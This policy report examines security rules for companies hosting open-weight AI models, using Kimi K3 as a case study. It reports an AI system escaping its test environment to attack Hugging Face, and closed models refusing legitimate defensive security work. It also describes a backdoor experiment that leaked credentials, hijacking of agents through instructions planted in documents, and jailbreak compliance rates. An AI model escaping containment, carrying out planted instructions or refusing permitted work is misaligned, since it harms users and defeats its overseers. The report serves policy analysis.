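# Security Requirements for Companies That Host Open-Weight AI Models

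## What a host of open-weight models does and what a review could check

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download such a model, run it and modify it. Running a large one takes expensive hardware, so many customers instead pay a third-party host, a company that runs a model it did not develop and sells access to it, usually at a price per token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a benchmark of hosting services, reports that popular open models such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B have 20 or more hosts.

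A security requirement would let a company sell access to open-weight models it hosts only if it passed a security review, guaranteed that the service was secure, or checked who its customers were. US officials have come close to such a rule more than once, with a 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their customers and a later reported White House draft on hosting Chinese models. China, the European Union and some US states already place duties on hosts. Whether any such rule improves security depends first on what a host can see and control.

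### The path of a request

Suppose a small software firm wants a model to find errors in its code. The firm's program sends the code and an instruction, together called the prompt, to a router, a service that passes each request to one of several hosts. OpenRouter is one such service. According to its documentation, *Provider Routing*, the router by default compares what each host actually charges, how fast it answers and how often it fails, then picks one at random, favouring the hosts that do best on these measures. If a request fails, the router tries another host. Two requests from the same firm can therefore go to different companies. The firm can limit the choice, for example to hosts that do not collect user data, but OpenRouter warns that its labels for hosts' data policies are not definitive.

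The router also handles the text of requests. OpenRouter keeps metadata on every request, such as token counts and latency, and screens prompts for child sexual abuse material. It stores prompts only if the customer opts in, the screening flags something, or the request goes to a service that keeps text to prevent abuse.

The prompt then reaches the host. Gao and colleagues' catalogue of 33 providers includes hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft), makers of specialised chips such as Cerebras and Groq, platforms such as Together and Fireworks that sell model access on graphics processors, and decentralised networks of machines. Almost all of them need the prompt in readable form because the model cannot process it otherwise. The host can log the prompt, keep it for a month or delete it at once. According to OpenRouter, each host sets its own policy on retention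 and training. The host can also run a filter over the prompt and refuse to answer.

The host also decides who can have an account, what proof of identity to require, and whom to ban. But if the software firm uses the router's shared capacity and has no account of its own with the host, the host's customer is the router, and the host may hold the firm's code without knowing whose it is.

The host then passes the prompt to its serving software, the program that loads the weights and produces an answer one token at a time. Several choices at this stage change the answer. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting swapped models, notes that hosts usually don't document the temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each token), the standing instructions they add to the prompt, or the serving software itself. Another choice is quantization, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory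 and money. The programmer Simon Willison has observed that most developers leave this step to hosts and volunteers. Gao and colleagues compared 19 versions of gpt-oss-120B on sale from different hosts. The six that used 8-bit numbers scored about 9 points lower on a mathematics competition test than the thirteen that used 16-bit numbers.

A host could also run a different, cheaper model under the advertised name. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this substitution and notes that the financial incentive is plain and the risk of detection has historically been low.

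A host may rent its graphics processors from a cloud provider, which gives another company control over the machines that hold the readable prompt. LiveKit, which sells access to other companies' models, tells customers that a promise to retain no data has to hold at the entry point, at the model provider and in the underlying infrastructure.

The answer goes back the same way, and the host can filter it, counts its tokens for the bill and may keep a copy. The firm receives text and a model name, but cannot directly check that the named model produced the text. An outsider can compare many answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, but honest hosts differ in temperature settings and software, so a difference alone does not prove that the host swapped the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) contrasts these outside audits with cryptographic methods, in which the host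 commits to a compressed record of the model's internal computation that a checker can test later. The cryptographic methods give stronger guarantees, but only if the host takes part. A reviewer with legal power over the host could require that, while a customer of one small host can hardly insist on it.

The model's developer does not receive the prompt, cannot suspend the account, and cannot make the host install a newer version or keep a filter switched on. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this loss of control. The developer also loses control of the model's behaviour, because hosts and customers can fine-tune an open model, that is, train it further on data of their choosing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models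 quickly and cheaply. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had a milder version of the problem when other companies served its models badly. It released a tool, presented in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, that lets users test whether a host runs the model accurately. A developer in that position has little influence beyond its licence terms and a test of this kind.

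### Four risks

"Security" in hosting covers at least four separate dangers, though arguments often treat them as one. A host can do much more about some of them than others.

One danger is that customers' data leaks from the host. Prompts contain source code, contracts and medical questions, and a host with thousands of customers collects them in one place. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes an intrusion in July 2026 into the production systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open models and also passes requests on to hosts. The intrusion shows that such companies are targets, though it doesn't by itself show that intruders reached any customer's prompts. Reducing this danger is almost entirely up to the host, which can use access controls, encryption, monitoring and short retention periods. Auditors of ordinary cloud services have long experience with all four.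 The model's country of origin matters little here, because weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data back to the developer on their own.

A different danger is that the host runs something other than what the developer published, or runs it on vulnerable software. Somebody may have altered the weights between the developer's server and the host's, or planted malicious code in one of the many open-source packages that serving software relies on. Defense One (2026) reported a warning from Amazon's cloud division that attackers now use AI to poison open-source code libraries in ways that other AI security programs miss. Hosts can reduce these risks considerably by taking weights only from the developer, patching their software, and checking a cryptographic signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue so that users can verify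 where a file came from and that it is intact.

A signature does not protect against harm that was in the weights before they were signed. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. If the developer put it there, or someone tampered with the training data, the backdoored file will still have a valid signature. The evidence for this comes from experiments. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes one in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small model using only published weights, training data that anyone can download, and one rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, a coding tool from OpenAI, the trigger caused it to hand over the project's credentials.

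That harm took place in the customer's tools, where the credentials were, and a host serving the same model would have seen only another piece of outgoing text. Hosts can lower this risk somewhat, but not eliminate it, by screening models before offering them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents groundwork for a practical scanner. Microsoft scans some of the models it hosts but tells customers that no scan can detect every malicious action, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*.

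The last danger comes from customers who use a sound model on a secure host to do harm. The best-known recent example involves a closed model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that someone had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. A company that hosts open models can respond much as Anthropic can, by filtering requests, watching for patterns and closing accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern models in use, finds that fine-tuning removes safeguards built into a model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. But those controls apply only to requests that pass through the platform. A user who is refused can, with enough money and skill, download the same weights and run them on rented chips.

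Protecting against leaks also conflicts with protecting against misuse. If a host deletes every prompt immediately, intruders can't steal them, but the host can't examine them when it suspects a customer of misuse. Developers of closed models have the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI is testing a system that would send the company a narrow safety signal without exposing prompts or responses. A rule that only required hosts to be "secure" would leave them guessing which danger the government meant.

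### The Microsoft and Nvidia checklist

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance on the risks of open-weight models. The guidance is voluntary and written for companies that run such models on their own infrastructure. It is still a fair guide to what a standard for hosts might contain, since a host also takes a published model file and runs it for the people who use it.

The two companies point out that a closed model usually comes with guardrails and security monitoring run by its provider, while an open model often comes as only the model files, so whoever runs it has to supply the rest. In their view, a system's risk depends on its use and the surrounding safeguards as well as its openness. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), Microsoft's announcement of the guidance, therefore tells companies to work out what they are using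 the model for, what could go wrong in that setting, and what evidence and controls they need.

The guidance then sorts the possible harms into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, the interaction of people with AI, and bias) and thirty narrower types. Its most concrete advice, as Markovic relates it, is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first confirm by signature that the file it received is the one the developer published, and only then test what the model does, because testing behavior can't confirm the file's identity. This matters for hosts that quantize models, because fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. A host that checked only the quality of the answers would miss the damage.

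When a customer buys from a host, these duties are split between the two companies. The host can check the signature, patch the software and guard the logs. Only the customer knows whether the model is drafting marketing copy or has the passwords to a production database, and ProjectDiscovery's experiment suggests that what the model can access matters a great deal. A review of the host alone would miss this.

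Both publishers have a commercial interest in open models. Microsoft hosts them, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and both signed a July 2026 letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on them, according to ComplexDiscovery. Their advice on signatures is still sound, but they didn't need to say what happens when a company ignores it. The guidance recommends recording an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. A regulator would have to decide whether the host may serve that model at all.

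### Six choices in any host review

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, argues that a rule works better the more precisely its drafters identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Making a hosting rule that precise requires six decisions.

A model could trigger the review because of its developer's country, its measured abilities, the computing power used to train it, or the public release of its weights. Country is the easiest criterion to write into a rule, but it is a poor guide to what a model is built from. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out that a publisher's home country does not establish technical independence, and that some Nvidia models build on weights from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A rule that named Chinese models would have to specify whether it covers these Nvidia models.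 Any trigger also has to address modified copies, since hosts routinely serve quantized and fine-tuned versions of the original.

**Which companies does the rule cover?** The software firm's request passed through a router, a host and perhaps a separate owner of the chips. The duty could fall on any of these companies. The router knows the customer, the host reads the prompt, and the chip owner may know neither. Limiting the rule to hyperscalers would make it simple to enforce, but Ansari warns that rules aimed only at the largest clouds leave much of the use of open-weight models ungoverned. A rule covering every company with a server would include firms running a model for their own staff.

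A review could hold hosts to several kinds of standard, of which ordinary information security is the most familiar. The research institute RAND has drawn up controls for systems that hold model weights, including isolated storage and regular vulnerability scans. These controls are largely meant to prevent theft, which is not a concern for weights that anybody can download, but they also guard against tampering. A stricter standard could require signed weights, disclosure of quantization, filters against misuse, or checks on customers. A standard could also require a result rather than a procedure, such as a guarantee that the model is safe. But given what Microsoft concedes about its own scans, hosts could not establish that a model is free of backdoors, so they would have no basis for guaranteeing it.

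The obvious candidates to carry out a review are a government agency, an accredited private auditor and the host itself. Outsiders can check some things by sending test prompts, which costs little and requires no permission, but they can't learn how long a host keeps its logs that way. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms in his survey already have commercial technology behind them, but that they are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates. Self-assessment, which also depends on the host's honesty, would therefore be weakest for the hosts that most need checking.

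**What follows from passing or failing?** A strict rule would require a host that fails to stop serving the model. A government could instead make passing a condition for selling to its own agencies, publish the results and let customers decide, or give hosts that pass some protection from lawsuits. The effects also depend on whether a company must pass once for its whole service or again for every model. Approving each model separately would allow closer examination of each file, but it would delay new releases while they waited for review. A host with many customers and other products can bear that delay more easily than a start-up can.

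Serving software changes constantly, and a host can switch to cheaper 8-bit weights the day after an inspection. Gao and colleagues' benchmark repeats its quality tests daily and compares each service with a reference copy weekly, which gives some idea of how often a reviewer would have to check. A host's continuing duties might include reporting breaches, telling customers about changes to a model, and keeping records of customers' identities. Ansari notes a practical problem with keeping identity records. Customer checks for training deal with a few large, identifiable buyers running long jobs, whereas a host answers a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by other programs.

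### Reviewing the host and reviewing the model

Host review differs from pre-release review, in which a government tests a model before its developer publishes it. Pre-release reviewers test what the model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and how well its safeguards hold. They deal with the developer, usually once. Testing before release is critical for open weights because publication is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar position on the American federal review, arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that they should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

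A model can pass such a test and still reach customers through a host that stores their prompts carelessly. Gao and colleagues measured 19 versions of one published model, gpt-oss-120B, and found that they differed in accuracy, speed and price. Examining the original file would not have revealed those differences. A host with excellent security can also serve a model that gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, and a review of its servers and staff would find nothing wrong.

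Reviews before release and reviews of hosts also apply to different organizations. A US agency cannot make a laboratory in Beijing submit a model before publishing it, but it can regulate an American company that wants to sell access to that model. According to SecurityBrief Asia, more people who work in security now think that limiting how a tool is used works better than limiting who may have it, since attackers tend to get hold of tools anyway. However, a host review affects only the copies that regulated companies run, while a decision before release affects every later copy, including those that people download and run themselves. Regulated hosts may account for a small share of the use of a model that fits on a laptop, but they could account for most of the use of the largest models, which need hardware that few customers own.

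## Kimi K3: who hosts a frontier open-weight model and who depends on it

Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3, a very large model, on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The release prompted officials in Washington to float restrictions on Chinese models. If the United States regulates hosting, K3 and its successors will probably be among the first models affected.

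### Capability, price and licence

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its network is divided into parts called experts, and only a few of them process each token. According to Moonshot's description on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, the model has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation, but a host still has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory because the next token may need different experts.

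At release, K3 came close to the best closed models. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it ranked fourth on testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, a little behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 roughly matched both on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures command-line work (88.3, against 88.0 and 88.8). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools, below Fable 5's 53.3.

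Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of the same size, on October 23. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, the first time a model about to become open had scored so well against the leaders. Moonshot had released the weights by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before publishing the weights.

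Price was a large part of K3's appeal. Just Security describes it as dramatically lower than that of comparable American models, but the advantage has since shrunk. In November the most common list price for K3 on OpenRouter was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro, which Willison points out is the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At list prices, K3 itself now costs more than at least one capable closed model.

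Moonshot's licence for K3, posted on Hugging Face, lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, but it sets special terms for hosts, defined as businesses that sell access in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the model's inputs, parameters or training data. A host must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, so every hyperscaler exceeds it, however little K3 it sells. Routers that only relay requests and companies that use the model only internally are exempt. The licence also requires very large products to display the name "Kimi K3".

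The licence has no security conditions beyond a general duty to obey the law. It also disclaims all warranties, so a host that had to guarantee K3's safety to a government would have no promise from Moonshot to rely on.

The revenue threshold gives Moonshot some control over which large companies sell K3. If the US government barred American firms from making contracts with Moonshot, large hosts without an agreement could not lawfully start selling the model, while hosts under the $20 million threshold could continue selling it.

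### The companies that host it

Moonshot sells K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service, where it sees the prompts and decides who may have an account and when to retire a model. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot will retire its older K2 series by the end of December. Customers who depend on a K2 model can then keep using it only if they find another host or run it themselves.

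Among the hyperscalers, Microsoft sells K3 but does not run it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry platform handles purchasing, identity, billing and governance, while the inference company Fireworks supplies the serving software and computing capacity. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, warns buyers that this is a "Non-Microsoft Product", that their data will leave Microsoft's systems, and that Foundry's documentation on where data stays does not apply. Microsoft does host an earlier Moonshot model itself, and lists it under *Kimi-K2.7-Code* in a category advertised as secure and managed by Microsoft. Because both models are in the same catalogue, a hurried buyer could easily miss the difference. A rule on hosts would have to specify whether Microsoft or Fireworks needs to pass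 the review for K3.

Amazon has hosted Moonshot's models since at least December 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) announced Kimi K2 Thinking on Bedrock, its service for running models on customers' behalf. For K3, Amazon wrote a guide, reposted as HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, that shows customers how to run the model themselves on chips rented from Amazon, which makes the customer the host rather than Amazon.

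The specialised inference companies are more numerous. OpenRouter's *Kimi K3* page listed 19 hosts in November, including Wafer, Relace, inference.net, Chutes and DigitalOcean. Some hosts sell more than one version, so there were 28 offers in total. Output prices ranged from $9.50 to $22.50 per million tokens, and speeds from 26 to 130 tokens per second. The busiest offer handled about 20% of K3's tokens on OpenRouter and the top four just under half, so no single host dominated.

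AI labs commonly brief selected hosts before a launch and share revenue with them, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero* (Umans, 2026). Umans, a small self-funded host, had no such arrangement for K3. It downloaded the weights when they became public, was serving the model to customers the same day, and ended the model's trial phase six days later.

If a rule had required every host to pass a separate review for K3, partners with early notice could have started preparing before the release, but Umans could not have. The partners would have had this head start even if the review had cost them and Umans the same.

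NVIDIA's catalogue entry for K3 lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. Nobody outside Moonshot can inspect that data for tampering, so outside reviewers can only test the finished weights.

### The customers

The number of Americans who depend on these hosts is hard to estimate. Just Security writes that American companies widely use Chinese open models, and cites a letter in which 179 AI companies opposed restrictions, but it gives no usage figures. OpenRouter counts the tokens that pass through its router and publishes figures on how K3's traffic divides among hosts. Those figures can't support an estimate of the American share, because they don't show which country the customers are in and they leave out anyone who buys directly from a host, uses K3 through Microsoft or runs it privately.

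The hyperscalers' catalogues are indirect evidence of demand. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced models from five Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and Z.ai, the maker of GLM. Amazon presumably expected its customers to pay for these models, but the catalogue listings don't show how much they pay.

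OpenRouter's data suggest that people use K3 to run AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and resend the whole history at each one. On the busiest offer, about 96% of input tokens were cached, meaning that the host had already processed the same text and could reuse its work, at about a tenth of the normal price. Umans saw about 90% reuse when it replayed agent traffic on its own servers. Start-ups building coding tools are a likely source of such traffic, because they need a capable model at a low price per token and usually don't own the hardware to run it.

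Larger enterprises have other reasons to use a host, such as being able to buy K3 through Foundry under their existing Microsoft accounts, with the same billing and identity controls as their other software. K3 appeals to researchers because they can examine and retrain its weights, although a university group without its own cluster would still have to rent time on someone else's. The clearest example of a public body working with K3 is the US standards agency NIST, which has done a preliminary analysis of the model, according to Just Security.

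Security teams have an unusually strong case for open models. During the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which Just Security attributes to an OpenAI system that escaped its test environment, the company asked an American closed model to help analyse the attack. The model classified the request as attempted hacking and refused. Hugging Face then successfully used GLM 5.2, running on its own machines. Moonshot's published results for K3 include similar refusals. On its in-house set of 80 programming tasks, some of them about cybersecurity, Claude Fable 5 refused or fell back on 14, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards stopped 10. Moonshot designed the test and had an interest in publishing the result, but strict safeguards do block some legitimate defensive work. A rule requiring hosts to filter K3 requests in the same way could cause the same problem.

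### What it costs to leave a host

A customer that lost its host, or disliked the new conditions, could download K3 and run it on rented machines. Whether that is realistic depends on how much memory the model needs, how much the machines cost to rent, and how much the customer uses the model.

Kimi K3's weights are 25 gigabytes too large for a standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, even before the server sets aside any memory for users' conversations. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,536. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, reports a measured download size of 1,561 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up only 1,400 gigabytes, but Moonshot uses a format called MXFP4, which adds a shared scaling factor for each block of 4-bit numbers,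 and other parts of the model add more.

The customer therefore needs either a second B200 server or one server with eight of the newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports late-November rents of $9.52 an hour for a B200 chip and $10.85 for a B300. Over a month of 730 hours, two B200 servers cost about $111,000 and one B300 server about $63,000.

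The B300 server's monthly rent would pay for 1.6 million requests from a host that charges by the token. This assumes the request that Umans used in its speed tests, with 8,192 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and nothing cached, which costs about 4 cents at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Self-hosting is cheaper above 1.6 million requests a month, provided that the server can keep up. That volume averages 609 output tokens per second.

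| Rented machines | Memory left after loading K3 | Rent per month | Output tokens per second needed to break even | Output tokens per second that Umans measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | None (25 GB short) | $56,000 | Cannot run K3 | Cannot run K3 |
| 16 B200 | 1,511 GB | $111,000 | 1,069 | 431 |
| 8 B300 | 743 GB | $63,000 | 609 | 552 normally, 907 at most |
| 16 B300 | 3,047 GB | $127,000 | 1,218 | 1,163 |

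On these figures, the B200 pair never pays for itself, and the single B300 server does so only if the customer keeps it busier than Umans considered comfortable, day and night. An office that used it only during working hours would fall far short. K3.1 Pro weakens the case for self-hosting further. At Moonshot's price of $2 and $10, the B300 server would need 914 tokens per second to break even, slightly more than the most Umans got from it with K3.

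Several things could change the threshold. A long contract might lower the rent, and halving the rent would halve the required traffic. Caching cuts the host's price for the sample request to about 1.8 cents if the customer pays the average input price on OpenRouter's busiest offer, but it also lets a self-hoster's server handle more requests. The table excludes engineers' salaries and backup capacity. Umans recommends a basic production unit of four B300 servers, which would rent for about $253,000 a month, plus further units in case one fails.

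Large operators pay much less per token. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* calculates a cost of $0.12 per million tokens for a well-tuned installation at hyperscaler prices. Its speed figure, 3,976 tokens per second per chip, probably includes input tokens, so it can't be compared with Umans's. Together, the cost and speed figures imply that a chip costs the operator about $1.70 an hour, less than a fifth of the November rent for a B200. Much of a large host's advantage comes from cheap chips, which a small customer can't get by copying the host's software.

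The customers who could leave their host are those with heavy, steady traffic and engineers to manage it, or those that already have suitable servers. The licence allows internal use without an agreement with Moonshot. A small software firm sending 50,000 of these requests a month pays a host about $2,000, and would pay more than thirty times as much to run K3 itself.

An attacker may need the model for only a day or two, and a B300 server costs about $2,100 a day at November's rent. Hyperstack also ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, after downloading the weights in about half an hour and starting the system in eleven minutes. That system could hold only about 140,000 tokens of conversation at once, which is poor for a business but could be enough for one person. A rule on hosts would add only a modest expense for an attacker able to do this, unless it also covered the companies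 that rent out the chips.

Ordinary customers could also move abroad. The simplest alternative is Moonshot's own service, which would send American prompts to the Chinese developer. A rule meant to protect customers' data could expose more of that data if it drove out American hosts but left Moonshot's service available. Foreign hosts don't necessarily depend on Nvidia; TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its chips.

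### Could another open model replace it?

For smaller jobs, the answer is often yes. Of the 18 models that AWS added to Bedrock in December 2025, 14 came from American or European developers: Google, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI. Most were small, and some had special purposes, such as handling speech or screening text for safety. Customers who use small models also have less need of a host. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), a study of the program llama.cpp, explains that reducing weights to 4 bits allowed a 7-billion-parameter model to fit in an ordinary computer's memory. K3 has 400 times as many parameters as that model.

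There has been less choice among the most capable open-weight models. When AWS added its six Chinese models in February, it called them "the most capable open weights models available today". The only other open model in Moonshot's comparison for K3 was GLM-5.2, also Chinese, and it scored lower than K3 on nearly every test run on both. In October, Franzen (2026) expected K3.1 Pro to become the world's top open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights (*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

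Western developers are still releasing open models, including Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4 recently. Whether either could replace K3 depends on the work. A firm that summarises documents may notice no difference, but one that runs coding agents for hours would have to test the replacement on its own projects, because small differences in reliability add up over hundreds of steps. A broad ban on Chinese models could also remove some American substitutes, such as the Nvidia models built on Qwen.

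Many customers would probably turn to a closed model instead. Now that GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same per token as K3.1 Pro, a start-up that chose K3 for its price might lose little by switching. A company that retrained K3 on its own data would lose that work, and one that must keep its prompts on its own machines could not use a closed model through the developer's service. Hugging Face had already tried a closed model before it turned to GLM 5.2.

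## The White House draft that would have made hosts guarantee security

In July 2026, days after Kimi K3 went on sale, Axios revealed that the White House had considered an executive order on companies that host Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, American companies could have hosted these models only if they could "guarantee security and take liability if it were breached". Axios' follow-up, *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), dates the idea to 2025.

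The draft order's text is not public. Axios summarised it in one sentence, citing an unnamed source close to the administration, so it is unclear what a host would have had to guarantee, to whom, and for how long. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked the order, along with several other measures against Chinese models. Some of those officials have since left, and Axios reported in July that support for restrictions was growing again.

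### What a host could promise

A guarantee can mean that the host has followed certain procedures, or that a harm will not happen and the host will pay if it does. The second kind makes sense only where the host controls whether the harm happens.

A host could promise, for example, to delete customers' prompts within a day and report any intrusion. But if a host serves both K3 and Meta's Llama, an order covering only Chinese models would protect only some of its customers, even though intruders who reach its logs could read the prompts sent to either model.

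A host could also guarantee that it runs the file the developer published, which an inspector can check by comparing the host's copy with the published file. A host that quantizes the weights would also have to document the conversion. The host could promise to install security patches for its serving software quickly, but it could not promise that the software has no undiscovered flaws.

A host cannot verify that a model has no backdoors, so its guarantee would work like an insurance policy. The host would charge a little more per token and pay out if a hidden trigger caused damage. Moonshot offers no warranty, so the host would bear the loss alone.

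Misuse is a different problem because the victim is usually not the host's customer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026 in which the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A guarantee to a host's customers would not have helped those banks, and if the attacker ran the model privately, there was no host to hold responsible.

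Axios' word "breached" suggests that officials were thinking mainly of intrusions, but the word is harder to apply to backdoored models. In ProjectDiscovery's experiment, such a model caused a coding tool to hand over credentials. If this happened to a real customer, the customer's systems would be breached while the host's remained secure. Under a fault-based rule, the host would owe nothing if it had screened the model with reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would owe the whole loss however careful it had been, provided the customer could prove that a backdoor, and not an ordinary coding error, had caused the loss.

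### Who would pay

An executive order probably could not create this liability on its own. Such orders normally end with a clause saying they create no rights that private parties can enforce in court. The government could instead require each host to sign an agreement accepting liability before serving a Chinese model. That agreement would have to override the limits in ordinary cloud contracts, which often cap what a provider owes at about a year of the customer's fees.

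The small software firm pays a host $2,000 a month for K3. If a breach cost the firm $1 million, a liability cap of one year's fees would limit what the host owed to $24,000. Without the cap, the host would owe the full $1 million, or about 42 years of the firm's payments.

A small host could not pay many such claims before going bankrupt, and its customers would then recover only a share of its remaining assets. Liability therefore gives customers weak protection against the hosts they have most reason to worry about. It might also lead a careful owner with something to lose to stop serving Chinese models, while a careless one with few assets might continue. To prevent this, the government could require minimum capital or insurance, but that would also be a barrier to entry.

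A hyperscaler could pay, but it would have much more to lose. If Chinese models bring in only a small part of its revenue, its lawyers might well advise dropping them. It could also pass the risk on by contract. Microsoft sells K3 but Fireworks runs it, so Microsoft could ask Fireworks, the smaller company, to cover any claims.

Insurers would have trouble pricing the risk. They set premiums from past claims, and there is no established record of claims for backdoored models. They also rely on claims not all arriving at once, but a backdoor in K3 would be present at all 19 hosts on OpenRouter's list, and an attacker who knew the trigger could use it against many customers in the same week. Insurers might also refuse to pay if the Chinese government had ordered the backdoor, which is the case that worries Washington most. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its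 standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks.

The cost of such a guarantee depends on how likely these models are to cause harm, which the US government has tried to measure.

### What government tests have found

The most detailed official tests come from CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the standards agency NIST. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of these tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware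 and copied users' login details in the simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

A host that guaranteed R1-0528's security would have been responsible for a large, known weakness. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded more broadly from the results that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Later tests do not support such a general claim about security.

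CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports much better results for another Chinese model. CAISI gave agents four kinds of malicious task, hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination, it chose the most effective of 31 public attacks. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open models, but not as long as the closed American ones. A rule based on the developer's country would treat GLM-5.2 and R1-0528 alike, although their resistance to hijacking differed greatly.

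GLM-5.2 did worse at refusing dangerous requests. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software and contained no malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

These comparisons are a limited guide to how secure a host's service would be. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. It warns that tests of Z.ai's service or of outside hosts might give different results, particularly on security and safeguards. A host could score higher if it added good filters, or lower if compressing the model had damaged its safeguards. To check a host's guarantee, the government would have to test the service the host sells.

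CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot published the weights. K3 scored 32% on a test of building software exploits, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never gained full control of the target program, the most serious outcome. The best American models, tested with their filters off, did so in about 20 of 41 cases. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting any of these tasks.

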